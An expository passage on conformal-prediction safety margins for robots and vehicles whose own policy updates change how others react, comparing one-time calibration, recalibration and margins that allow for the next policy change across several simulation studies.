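Suppose a robot's stable margin is 40 cm, but each centimetre above that makes the next calculated margin 1.2 cm too small, and each centimetre below makes it 1.2 cm too large. If the robot starts at 50 cm, it will go to 28, 54 and then 23 cm, swinging further each time. If it moves only halfway to each new value, it will go to 39 and then 40.1 cm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar remedy for retrained models, which adds a penalty to prevent large jumps. If each widening of the margin instead leads to an even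 larger widening, smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it.

Binny and Dixit simulated two or three vehicles crossing paths. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle simulations, while all three did in the three-vehicle simulations. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. Methods that calibrated once used the same total number of calibration runs as methods that recalibrated.

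| Method | Missed predictions, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success | Missed predictions, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated four times | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The same calibration made the margin so wide with two vehicles that they sometimes blocked each other, and far too narrow with three. Recalibration brought the miss rate close to the target in both cases, but with three vehicles it raised the success rate only when the predictor was also retrained.

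The margins can also fail to converge, as they did in the three-vehicle test without retraining. Success went up and down, from 87.5% to 89.5%, then 81.0%, then 87.5%. The margins seemed to settle by the fourth round, but they started to swing again when the experimenters continued, most strongly when each step was large. A small change between two rounds therefore doesn't prove that a margin is stable.

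Even when the margin does converge, the guarantee doesn't cover the earlier rounds, which can be dangerous. With two vehicles, the margin became too narrow in the second round, and 6.5% of runs ended in a collision. By the fourth round, the collision rate had fallen to 0.5%.

### Allowing for the next change in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, aim for a guarantee in every round. They make each new margin large enough to cover both the latest errors and the largest increase that the coming policy update could cause:

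new margin = margin for the latest errors + κ × (change in margin)

Here κ is an upper limit on how much the errors can grow for each centimetre of change in the margin. Suppose the robot's margin is 200 cm, its latest errors need only 80 cm, and κ is 0.5. Shrinking the margin to 80 cm, a 120 cm change, could add as much as 60 cm of error. The robot can safely shrink it to 120 cm, because an 80 cm change could add at most 40 cm of error, and 80 + 40 = 120. The formula for the new margin works only if κ is below 1, and the proof that the margin eventually settles requires κ below one third.

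A simulation of a car and a pedestrian tested this, starting with a very wide margin. The pedestrian moved away when the car came near, but the car's predictor ignored this reaction. When the car only recalibrated after each round, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. This was probably because the wide margin had kept the car at a distance, so the pedestrian walked almost as predicted and the errors looked small. The car then drove closer, and the pedestrian reacted. A cautious delivery robot could make the same mistake, because caution can make people look more predictable than they are. When the car also allowed for the next change in its policy, coverage met the 90% target throughout, while the margin still shrank and the car's route improved.

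In a second test, a simulated drone flew among five others and reduced its margin from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds. But it avoided collisions in every run with every method, including those without the allowance. The other drones had trained among neighbours that also avoided collisions, so small changes in one drone's policy hardly affected them.

The problem can also arise without other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a calibrated margin turns a system that is always safe into one that always fails. The world model in the example has the effect of the controls backwards. The original policy gives a fixed command that happens to move the system away from danger. Because the model's errors are large, calibration produces a large margin. To respect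 that margin, the controller steers hard in the direction the model predicts is safe, which drives the system into danger.

In the same paper, a simulated robot crossed a maze with 17 obstacles. With a target of 90%, coverage was 66.8% after a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration after each update, and 99.8% with both recalibration and the allowance. Despite these differences, the robot avoided collisions in every run with all three methods.

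*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots. Six simulated drones of two types carried a load together, with margins for unknown errors in the force each one applied. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.9% for one type and 96.1% for the other, again with a 90% target. If no new margin passes the safety check, the team returns to its original margin, which its designers must already know to be safe.

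In both the maze and the load-carrying test, coverage was well above the target. The margins were wider than necessary because they allowed for the largest possible reaction. The guarantee also depends on κ being right. Cherenson and Panagou could calculate the equivalent limits from their simulator's equations, but no equation describes how strongly hospital visitors react to a robot. Engineers can estimate κ from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

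### Small updates, fresh data, or both?

Keeping each update small isn't enough to preserve calibration, because the effects can add up. If each of ten updates changes 5% of the cases in the same direction, the last policy can differ from the first in half of its cases. Mittal and Gupta's bound then guarantees only that a 90% range that hasn't been recalibrated will cover at least 40% of cases.

Recalibration alone always lags the policy by one update. That may be enough if each update changes little, but in the car simulation it failed badly at first. So when others react to the agent and it needs valid ranges throughout, it has to limit or allow for each policy change, then collect new errors before the next. *C-GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models, similarly bounds the coverage lost to a shift and recalibrates at each training checkpoint to reduce that loss. The main exception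 is a change that affects only how often familiar situations occur, because the agent can then reweight its old errors instead of collecting new ones.

Collecting new errors can take a lot of data, since each whole run counts as only one error. The car simulation used 1,000 runs per round, and the maze used 200. Both use a formula that gives 95% confidence of 90% coverage on new runs, but only if the margin covers more than 90% of the recorded errors, about 94% with 1,000 runs and about 99% with 200. With fewer than 150 runs, the formula gives no valid margin. Cherenson and Panagou use a sharper formula that works with as few as 29 runs, but the margin must then equal the largest recorded error. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would need 20 days to collect 1,000 runs and less than a day to collect 29.

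Smaller updates also require more rounds, and each round has up to a 5% chance that its calibration data are misleading. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one bad calibration could reach about 40% if the rounds are independent, and 50% if they aren't.

The floor keeps wearing while the robot changes its policy. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at different times produces the same data, and the iterative methods make similar assumptions. If the floor changes between rounds, the new errors reflect both the wear and the policy change. Adaptive conformal inference would widen the range after misses from either cause, but it guarantees coverage only on average over time.

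Calibration is especially hard for a policy trained in advance for next month's slippery floor, because the policy can differ greatly from the current one and the robot has no errors from that floor to reweight. The robot could introduce the policy gradually, starting with a wide margin in a few quiet corridors, but it would have to start early enough to collect the data before the floor becomes dangerous.
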